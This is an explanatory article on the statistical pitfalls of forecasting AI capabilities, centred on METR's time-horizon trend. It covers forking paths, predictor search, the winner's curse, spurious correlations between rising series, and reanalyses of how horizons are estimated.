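# Predictor search and forking paths in quantitative forecasts of AI capabilities

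## What a capability forecast is and where choices enter

A capability forecast estimates what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will reach a given level of performance. Some forecasters rely on judgement and survey experts or run prediction markets. Others use statistics, most commonly trend extrapolation (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). They take an indicator (a quantity with a recorded history) and extend its past pattern towards a target (the thing to be forecast). The classic success is from 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, continued the trend, and predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov, which happened in 1997.

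Capability forecasts matter for safety because many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safety measures based on how capable their systems are in tests. Whoever fits a trend decides what to measure, what to plot it against, which curve to draw and which years to include. Others with the same data might draw a different line, even though a fitted trend can look mechanical. When forecasters make these choices after seeing the data, the forecast can seem to predict better than it does.

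### From test scores to a date

A capability forecast usually starts with results from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest, making a financial program run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks and then ran AI models on the same ones.

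They used the results to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The name is misleading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

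The trend runs through twelve frontier models, that is, models among the most capable at the time of their release. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line by least squares:

log(horizon) = α + β × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so a single number describes the trend: the doubling time, here 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. What remains is to pick a threshold and read off a date. The authors picked one month of human work, or 167 hours. In an appendix they do the sum from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, using a slightly different doubling time of 218 days:

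167 hours ÷ 39 minutes ≈ 257 ≈ 2⁸, which is eight doublings

8 × 218 days ≈ 4.8 years

That gives autumn 2029, counting from o1's release in December 2024. With a doubling time of 207 days instead of 218, the date is mid-2029, the central estimate in the main text, so a difference of 11 days moves the date by about three months. Choices that change the trend line's slope affect the date far more than choices that shift the line up or down. According to the paper, the date would slip by only 0.6 years if every horizon were half as long as measured, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

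This forecast involved many decisions of both kinds. The table lists some of them, with alternatives the authors tried or considered.

| Decision | What the authors chose | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80%, which makes horizons 4 to 6 times shorter but leaves the doubling time at 204 days |
| Length of a task | Geometric mean of successful human attempts | The best or the worst human time |
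| Scoring | Pass or fail | Partial credit |
| Weight of similar tasks | Less weight for tasks from large families | Equal weight |
| Predictor | Public release date | Estimated training date |
| Curve | Exponential | Linear, hyperbolic or double exponential |
| Years fitted | 2019 to 2025 | 2024 and 2025 only, which puts half the probability in 2027 or late 2026 |

Kwa and colleagues write that their analysis "involved many somewhat arbitrary choices". They re-ran it with many of the alternatives and found the results largely robust. This supports the forecast, though they mostly changed one choice at a time.

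The one-month threshold is a judgement too. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" defends it partly by arguing that new employees begin to generate economic value after about a month. The threshold is also well beyond the range that the tasks can measure. METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and a month of work is about ten times that.

### How the choices multiply

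A specification is one complete set of choices: measure, predictor, curve, fitting window (the span of dates whose data go into the trend) and estimation method. The number of possible specifications is the product of the options at each decision. An analyst with five measures, four predictors, four curves and five fitting windows has 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 400 specifications. Every further yes-or-no decision doubles the total. *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026), a paper on how to display many analyses at once, uses the example of a study on whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions give 144 specifications, and two more, on how to treat outliers and unusually influential data points, bring the number to 1,728.

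*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took four measures, prepared the data in four ways and fitted eight curves to each combination, which makes 128 fits. One version of the data counted a model as "frontier" only if it beat every earlier release, while another counted every main numbered release from three large developers. The broad conclusions held across all four ways of preparing the data, but the choice of measure made more difference. Three measures showed that progress had sped up, while the fourth, an index of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. An analyst who had used only WeirdML would therefore have reported no acceleration, without making any error in the arithmetic.

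A large number of specifications does not by itself discredit a forecast, since many of the 400 may give nearly the same date and some may make no sense. Linde and colleagues describe a dispute in political science over an analysis with 3.6 billion specifications. The analysts took it as a sign that the field's findings were fragile, but a critic replied that many of the specifications violated the assumptions of their regressions. The estimates became more stable once most of those were removed. Counting specifications shows how many opportunities there are for a different answer, but forecasters have to run them to find out how much the answers differ.

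### Fit and skill

In-sample fit is how well a curve matches the data the analyst used to choose and estimate it. The exponential trend in time horizons fits very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, meaning the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logged horizons. But a good in-sample fit is easy to get, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass close to any twelve points. Kwa and colleagues declined to fit more flexible curves for that reason.

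A backtest is harder to pass. The analyst hides the later data, forecasts them from the earlier data and scores the result. Harder still is a forward test, on data that did not exist when the forecaster fixed the forecast. Either way the error needs something to stand against, because an error of two points is excellent if the quantity moved by thirty and useless if it moved by one. The usual yardstick is a baseline forecast, a simple rule that any method should beat, such as no change or a continuation of the past average rate. Skill is then

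skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has 0, and a worse one goes negative.

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, by its own count, into one score. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by placing the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

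Suppose an analyst at the end of 2025 had fitted a least-squares line to the nine reasoning models on that frontier so far. Four more models joined it by June 2026, and the line would have missed their scores by 1.46 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 4.67 points, so the line has a skill of 0.69 against that baseline. The other simple baseline continues from the last score at the average pace between the first model and the ninth. It would have missed by only 0.64 points, so the line has a skill of −1.28 against it.

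Four models in half a year are too few to show which rule is better in general. This is also not a clean backtest, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly and old scores can shift when new results come in. Still, the forecast was the same in both comparisons, and its skill was either fairly good or very poor depending on the baseline.

### Forking paths

Psychologists ran into the general problem first. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers leave open while they collect and analyse data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to drop and which measures to combine. To show the effect of this freedom, the paper reported an experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another song. After adjustment for their fathers'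 ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth, a statistically significant difference. In simulations on pure noise, combining four common kinds of flexibility raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. The paper attributes the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis and researchers' desire to find something, rather than to dishonesty.

Many researchers still took this as an accusation and answered that they had run only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why that answer fails. Write y for the data, φ for the analyst's choices and T for the resulting test. An analyst who fixes φ in advance reports T(y; φ). An analyst who goes fishing computes T for several φ and reports the best result. Predictor search works the same way, since a forecaster tries several candidate predictors and keeps the one that fits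 best. With forking paths, the analyst runs a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but settles its details after looking at the data and would have settled them differently had the data looked different. The reported result therefore had many chances to come out striking, even though the analyst ran only one test.

Gelman and Loken discuss a study which found that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers pooled the two colours, but a pattern in pink alone would also have fit their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. A second team, publishing on a similar theme in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Both teams found significant results, and both could honestly say that they had followed the literature. Researchers do not feel that they are making choices in such cases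 because, in Gelman and Loken's words, "conditional on the data, each choice appears to be deterministic".

The time-horizon forecast also has a documented fork. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured only models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months, which fell to about three when they kept only the 2024 models. They did not trust either figure for extrapolation because they had so few models and such wide error bars, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that let them measure models back to 2019. The longer series gave the seven-month doubling time that they published. As a precaution, the people who wrote the new tasks did so before seeing how any AI model performed on them. This is good practice and was openly reported, but the decision to extend the series still depended on the data, since the team would have had less reason to do so if the two early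 trends had agreed closely. Extending it made the result less dramatic, with a slower trend and a later date.

Gelman and Loken say that multiple analysis paths do little harm where real differences are large and measurements are precise. The time horizon grew by a factor of about 3,300 from GPT-2 to o3, and no choice of curve or window will erase that growth. Finer claims, such as whether growth sped up in 2024, are more vulnerable. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 with which to assess that one. Forecasters can also gather more data, unlike the researchers Gelman and Loken describe who study wars and financial crises. New models keep arriving, and a forecaster who has fixed the method beforehand can test it on them.

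### Inflated fit, biased dates and narrow ranges

Choices made after seeing the data can damage a forecast in three ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

Someone who tries twenty predictors and keeps the best will report an inflated fit, because part of the match is luck, but the resulting forecast date may still be right.

The forecast may also be biased towards early or late dates. Searching for a good fit doesn't in itself favor either, so any bias must have another source, such as a preference for recent years when progress has lately been fast. In the time-horizon data, a fit to 2024 and 2025 alone gives an earlier date, and the decision to include data back to 2019 gave a later one. A forecaster who fixed every choice in advance can also be biased if the growth rate changes.

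Lastly, the stated uncertainty may be too narrow. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% range from mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the one-month threshold (their introduction has mid-2031 as the later end). They estimated the uncertainty mainly by resampling their tasks, runs and models thousands of times, and they say that real forecasts will have larger errors. Their calculation leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which they think account for most of their uncertainty. It also leaves out most of the other specifications. When they kept only the 2024 models, their own tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days. The same method gave about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Both figures fall outside the interval of 166 to 240 days, because resampling varies the data but keeps the measure and the years fixed.

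## How much searching alone can improve a fit

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how much searching among predictors inflates the fit. For example, a researcher could compare capability scores for twelve AI models, as many as Kwa and colleagues had for their time-horizon trend, with columns of random numbers. Even one column will fit slightly, because a short list of random numbers almost never has a correlation of exactly zero with the scores. With twenty columns, the researcher has twenty chances to find a good match.

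### The best of twenty useless predictors

Assume that the twelve scores are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). When the predictor is useless, R² then has a known distribution. The chance that it comes out below x is

F(x) = √x × [1 + (1−x)/2 + 3(1−x)²/8 + 5(1−x)³/16 + 35(1−x)⁴/128]

A single useless predictor has a median R² of about 0.05, because F(0.047) = 0.50. One useless predictor in twenty has an R² above 0.33, because F(0.33) = 0.95. An analyst using the conventional 5% test would declare a relationship at that level.

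With twenty independent predictors, the best R² is below x only if all twenty are, and the chance of that is F(x) to the twentieth power. The median of the best is the value at which this chance is one half:

F(x)²⁰ = 0.5

F(x) = 0.5^(1/20) = 0.966

x ≈ 0.376

Half of all such searches therefore end with a predictor that seems to explain more than about 38% of the variation. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes the 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

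Searching alone improves the fit much less when there is more data. With fifty independent models instead of twelve, the median R² for the best of twenty predictors falls to 0.09.

This is a deliberately bad case, since nobody picks predictors at random and some of the usual candidates are surely related to AI progress. It shows how much inflation is possible under the stated assumptions, but not how much there is in a particular published forecast. Estimating that would require knowing how many predictors the forecasters considered (including any they dropped after a glance at a chart), how much these resembled one another and how good they really were.

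### The winner's curse

Forecasters also search among methods, and may keep the one with the smallest error in a backtest. Each backtest covers a limited number of forecasts, so even if all the methods are equally good, their measured errors scatter around the true error they share. The standard error gives the typical size of that scatter. The method with the smallest measured error is then simply the luckiest one. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

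If the scatter is normal and independent, the expected luck of the best of K methods depends only on K. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for large K:

expected luck ≈ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/K) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × K))

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For twenty methods, this gives 0.423 × 1.645 + 0.577 × 2.088 = 1.90 standard errors. Exact integration gives 1.87, so the approximation is slightly high. The table uses exact values.

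| Candidates tried | Median R² of the best useless predictor, twelve models | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test | Expected luck of the best-looking method, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 99% | 2.51 |

Luck inflates the best fit most over the first few methods tried. Going from one method to five adds more inflation than going from five to twenty, and going from twenty to a hundred adds only about 0.6 of a standard error. Trying just five methods produces nearly half the inflation of trying a hundred.

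Suppose twenty methods and the baseline forecast all have a true average error of 10 points. Suppose also that the baseline's error is known exactly and that each method's backtest has a standard error of 2 points. The best-looking method will show an error of about 10 − 1.87 × 2 = 6.3 points. Its apparent skill is 1 − 6.3/10 = 0.37, although its true skill is zero.

Bailey and colleagues studied investment strategies, which analysts choose by testing them on past prices. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by its variability. They calculate that with five years of data, an analyst who tries more than 45 independent strategies is almost guaranteed to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, even if none of them has any merit. They add that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried.

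The optimizer's curse weakens when some candidates really are better than others. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated a choice among three options, each measured with a standard error of 1. When the options were equally good, the winner's measured value exceeded its true value by an average of 0.85. This excess fell to 0.54 when the true values were one unit apart, and to 0.07 when they were three units apart and the best option was chosen 98% of the time. An error in the original 2006 simulation had made the excess shrink much too fast, giving 0.22 for a one-unit gap. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly found the largest bias in simulated randomised experiments when samples were small, noise was high and the contestants were nearly tied.

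Near-ties are common among forecasting methods. A straight line and a slightly bent one, fitted to the same twelve models, often give similar forecasts a few months ahead, and it is hard to tell from a short backtest which is better.

### Candidates that resemble one another

The table assumes that candidate predictors are independent, but real ones overlap. An analyst might try training compute, the logarithm of training cost and the size of the training cluster, which measure nearly the same thing. When one of them happens to match the scores, the others tend to match too, so trying the second and third adds little to the chance of a lucky match.

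There is a simple formula for the case where every pair of methods has the same correlation ρ between their backtest errors. Each error then consists of a part that all the methods share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every method equally and cannot affect which one wins, so only the separate parts count, and they have a standard deviation of √(1−ρ) standard errors:

expected luck = √(1−ρ) × expected luck of K independent methods

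With ρ = 0.9, twenty methods give 0.316 × 1.87 = 0.59 standard errors, about as much as two independent methods (0.56). With ρ = 0.5, they give 1.32, about as much as six or seven independent methods. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the equivalent number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns underlie a set of correlated columns. Similarly, 400 specifications that mostly rearrange the same data may be worth only a few independent tries.

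Correlation between methods does not protect against luck that they all share, however. If the backtest happens to cover two unusually steady years, every trend method will look good, and comparing them will not reveal that the steady years are the reason.

Picking the best of many entries can inflate the top score on an AI leaderboard through luck alone. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation at 0.9 percentage points for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. The team drew 268 of the tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and compared the leader's score on that draw with the same entry's score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the differences and scaled the result down because smaller samples are noisier. During 2025 the top score rose thirteen times, and seven of those rises were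 smaller than 0.9 points.

As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across fourteen benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before their adjustment and 0.73 after it.

The inflation of 0.9 points is about half a standard error, since a score near 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the 173 models were equally capable and their results independent, luck would be expected to raise the top score by about 2.7 standard errors, or nearly 5 points. The actual inflation was much smaller because most of the models were too far behind to win by luck, and models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. It was slightly less than expected from picking the better of two equally capable, independent models.

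### Series that rise together

The discussion so far has assumed independent data points. But capability data are time series that mostly rise, and so are the usual predictors. Training compute, algorithmic efficiency (how much performance developers get from a given amount of compute), investment and release date have all increased along with benchmark scores. A predictor can therefore fit very well without any search.

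Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave the classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95. By the ordinary formula, the odds against such a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule imagined an enthusiast crediting both declines to the progress of science, but he thought it more sensible to call the correlation a fluke.

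The ordinary formula fails because it assumes each year's value is independent of the last. If each value is instead the previous value plus a small change, 46 years of data may contain only one long drift in each series, and two drifts are always correlated, either positively or negatively. Yule tested this with samples of only ten points, calculating 600 correlations for each kind of series. Between purely random series, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32. Between random walks, which he made by keeping a running total of randomly drawn numbers, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. He also tried series whose changes were themselves persistent, so that a rise tended to follow a rise. About 58% of the correlations between these unrelated series were above 0.8 or below -0.8. Frontier capability scores probably look most like this last kind.

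Economists were still publishing such fits, which econometricians call spurious regressions, half a century later. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and found that the usual 5% test gave a false positive about three-quarters of the time. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the share rose to 96% and the average adjusted R² was 0.59.

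Unlike in the first example in this section, longer series do not help. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, cite the result that the correlation between two unrelated random walks keeps a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long the walks are. They also found that distance correlation, a measure that detects curved relationships, averaged 0.51 for walks of 50 steps and 0.50 for walks of 5,000. Shuffling the dates of one series and recomputing the correlation, a common test of whether a match is due to chance, also fails because shuffling destroys the smoothness that caused the match. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, find that the standard deviation of Spearman's rank correlation settles at 0.47, only slightly lower than for ordinary correlation.

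Those walks had no built-in direction. Two series that both drift steadily upward correlate even more strongly, and nearly always positively. If each is a straight line in time plus unrelated scatter, the R² between them is approximately the product of their R² values with time. The time-horizon trend has an R² of at least 0.96 with release date, so any other steadily rising series with an R² of 0.95 with time would "explain" about 0.96 × 0.95 = 91% of the variation in time horizons, even if it had nothing to do with AI. An R² of 0.91 between compute and capability therefore shows little more than that both went up.

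### Taking out the trend

A more telling test removes the trend first. Fit a line through time to each series, keep what is left over and correlate the leftovers. The result follows from the three ordinary correlations, where c is capability, p the predictor and t time:

correlation of leftovers = (r_cp − r_ct × r_pt) ÷ √[(1 − r_ct²)(1 − r_pt²)]

Suppose the predictor had an R² of 0.94 with capability, when the shared trend alone would give 0.91. After the trend is removed, the correlation is 0.01455 ÷ 0.04472 ≈ 0.33, so the predictor accounts for about 11% of the variance that time left unexplained. With twelve models, the residuals need a correlation of about 0.60 to pass a 5% test, even if they are independent, so an analyst could not tell this predictor from a useless one. Release date can never pass because it is the trend. For compute, the test measures whether it adds any predictive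 power beyond release date.

The alternative is differencing, which compares the change in capability from each frontier model to the next with the change in compute, to see whether unusually large jumps in one came with unusually large jumps in the other. Models arrive at irregular intervals, so the calculation also has to account for the length of each gap. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing random walks brought the rate of false positives back to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a published regression of British consumption on government and other autonomous spending and the money stock, for 1947 to 1962. Its corrected R² was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes, where it had no explanatory value.

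Testing changes and removing a linear trend can both still give misleading results. When Granger and Newbold added random noise to their random walks, roughly as an imperfect benchmark adds error to measured ability, the test on changes still gave false positives about twice as often as it should. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a random walk with no trend on time yields an R² of about 0.44, and that the residuals move in cycles created by the procedure itself.

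Testing changes instead of levels can also lead a forecaster to reject a good predictor. The change between two scores contains the measurement errors of both, while the real progress from one model to the next may be small. Compute could drive most of the long-run rise in capability and still show no clear relation to it when changes are compared across twelve noisy data points. Granger and Newbold therefore recommended fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. For AI, neither a weak result in changes nor a high R² in levels shows which predictor is better, and a forward test is better evidence than either.

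### Fewer observations than models

All of this makes a list of twelve frontier models shorter than it looks. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. For two unrelated series in which each value has a correlation φ with the one before, Granger and Newbold use a formula that implies

effective sample size ≈ n × (1 − φ²) ÷ (1 + φ²)

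Twenty observations with φ = 0.9 are equivalent to 20 × 0.19 ÷ 1.81, or about two, independent ones. The formula is only approximate when φ is close to 1, but each new point in a smooth series does mostly repeat the last one. Even a moderate φ of 0.5, which might remain after an analyst removes the trend, reduces twelve models to the equivalent of about seven. With seven independent points, the median R² for the best of twenty useless predictors is 0.63, compared with 0.38 for twelve.

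Successive models from one company may also share much of their training data and methods, so if one does better than the trend predicts, the next probably will too. If a sample has four models from each of three companies, and deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same company, the twelve models give as precise an estimate of an average as 12 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4.8 independent models would. The loss of precision may be smaller for a slope, because a company whose models are always a little above the trend raises its early and late points alike.

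Shared tasks cause a different problem. The models behind the time-horizon trend were all tested on one set of tasks, as were the entries that Xu and colleagues examined, so adding new models does not average out an oddity in the tasks. If the tasks make all models look better by the same proportion, the trend line on a logarithmic scale moves up and keeps its slope. If the longer tasks happen to suit AI unusually well, the line becomes steeper, because the early models could not do long tasks at all and only the later ones benefit.

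Finally, a trend through record-setting models uses points selected for being high. The winner's curse affects each of them, and its effect can grow over time. Suppose true ability stayed constant while the number of equally good, independent models rose from 5 to 100. By the table above, the expected record would still rise from 1.16 to 2.51 standard errors above true ability. On a test like SWE-bench Verified, this increase is about 2.4 percentage points, or three times the median record gain of 2025. An analyst looking for a recent speed-up in the last few records is comparing differences of about that size.

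## Choosing and building the capability measure

Forecasters have to choose a measure of AI capability before they can look for a good predictor of it. Capability can't be measured directly, so researchers pick tasks, run AI models on them and use a statistical model to convert the passes and failures into a number. Others could reasonably do each of these steps differently. The time horizon is the best case to study because METR publishes its data and code, and outsiders have used them to recalculate it under other assumptions.

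### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's current suite, version 1.1, has 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks from the HCAST collection and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR built it from the original 170 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The two versions share 155 tasks, so a trend that appears in both does not count as an independent replication, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

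METR bases a task's length on how long people take to complete it successfully, but when it has too few usable attempts, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks with such estimates at 29%. The measured times are also biased in both directions. Tasks look shorter because people earn a bonus for being fastest and METR drops failed attempts. They look longer because people start each task without knowing the project, and METR thinks a professional who already knew it would usually be quicker.

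METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

When t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

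For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR's estimate of h is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and its figures imply a β of about 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so

80% horizon = 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 719 × 0.099 ≈ 71 minutes

If β were 1 and h stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be three hours. The 80% figure is therefore a second reading from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) warned in January that a model can end up with a shorter 80% horizon after improving on very long tasks, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. METR said that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it had wanted a method people could easily understand.

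A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model on the same task again therefore adds little information, and precision depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

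### How far one model's horizon can move

In March 2026 METR published a note in which Alexander Barry refitted the data in many ways, prompted by a mistake in METR's software. The software had penalised steep slopes, a common way to stabilise estimates, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

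Barry focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time. The table shows how several choices affect the estimates for that model. Figures marked "about" are rounded or calculated from percentages in the note.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Successes on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
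| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The second row is a thought experiment in which Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded on every short task. This is strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell by a quarter. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The data include no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep the curve low at that end.

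Barry also tried about a dozen other curves and smoothing methods. Across the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other models' horizons varied less. The version with one shared slope predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than any other version, including the one METR publishes.

Excluding public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from twelve hours to seven, the largest effect of any single change. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from RE-Bench, whose five problems are all public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, the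 full set gives the fairer estimate, but an analyst would still have had a sound reason to use only private tasks and publish the seven-hour figure.

The noise correction addresses a form of the winner's curse. Barry estimates that four out of five human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do those tasks. To correct for this, he adds more noise to the data, measures how the horizons change and extrapolates back to zero noise. He puts little weight on the exact result and cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

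Most of these alternatives shorten the 50% horizons of recent models. METR adopted its curve in 2025, before any model came near the end of the suite, so a search for impressive numbers cannot explain the pattern. It looks more like a bias that emerges as the suite runs short of tasks that are hard for the models. Barry finds that reasonable choices generally stay inside METR's confidence interval, but this is not very reassuring because the interval is so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Private tasks and the noise correction together lower the estimate to the bottom of that range. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities have become harder to measure.

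Nguyen and Fithian instead questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks using item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one.

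A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the era of GPT-4, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. When tested on groups of tasks left out of the fit, their statistical models scored better than METR's on all twelve measures used. The improvement is clear only when results are pooled across AI models, because the uncertainty for most individual AI models is too large.

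### Why the slope is steadier than the level

The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final trend. METR treats each time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of Barry's changes lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

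An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but shifts every forecast date by the same amount. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts dates by about eight months if the doubling time is 207 days. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Even an error that large would shift dates by less than two years at the same doubling time, provided the error is similar for all models.

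Only an error that grows or shrinks with capability can change the slope, and a long series dilutes it. Suppose that METR's task lengths are correct for the shortest tasks and twice too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. Horizons grew 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3, which is 11.7 doublings, and one of these would then be spurious:

true doubling time = 207 × 11.7 ÷ 10.7 ≈ 226 days

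The correction is only 9%, partly because the trend covers a long period. Over a shorter period in which measured horizons doubled three times, the same twofold error would account for one of the three doublings, and the true doubling time would be 50% longer than the measured one. Forecasts that rely on recent models are therefore much more sensitive to this kind of error.

The shape of the fitted curve matters little for a different reason. METR's log horizon is in effect a summary of how well a model does on the whole suite, and changing how difficulty depends on time alters the conversion into minutes but barely changes that summary. Nguyen and Fithian's method also yields an ability score for each model that makes no reference to minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published log horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do.

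ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in METR's task times. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the times for easy ones. Correcting this would lengthen the times for the harder tasks, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. The public data can't settle whether this bias exists, because testing it would require knowing who attempted which task.

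### Other tasks, other doubling times

All of these reanalyses use METR's tasks, but the slope also depends on the choice of tasks. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own suite and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. If the calculation in their appendix had used these rates, eight doublings from o1 would have reached the one-month threshold in early 2028 at the first rate or mid-2026 at the second.

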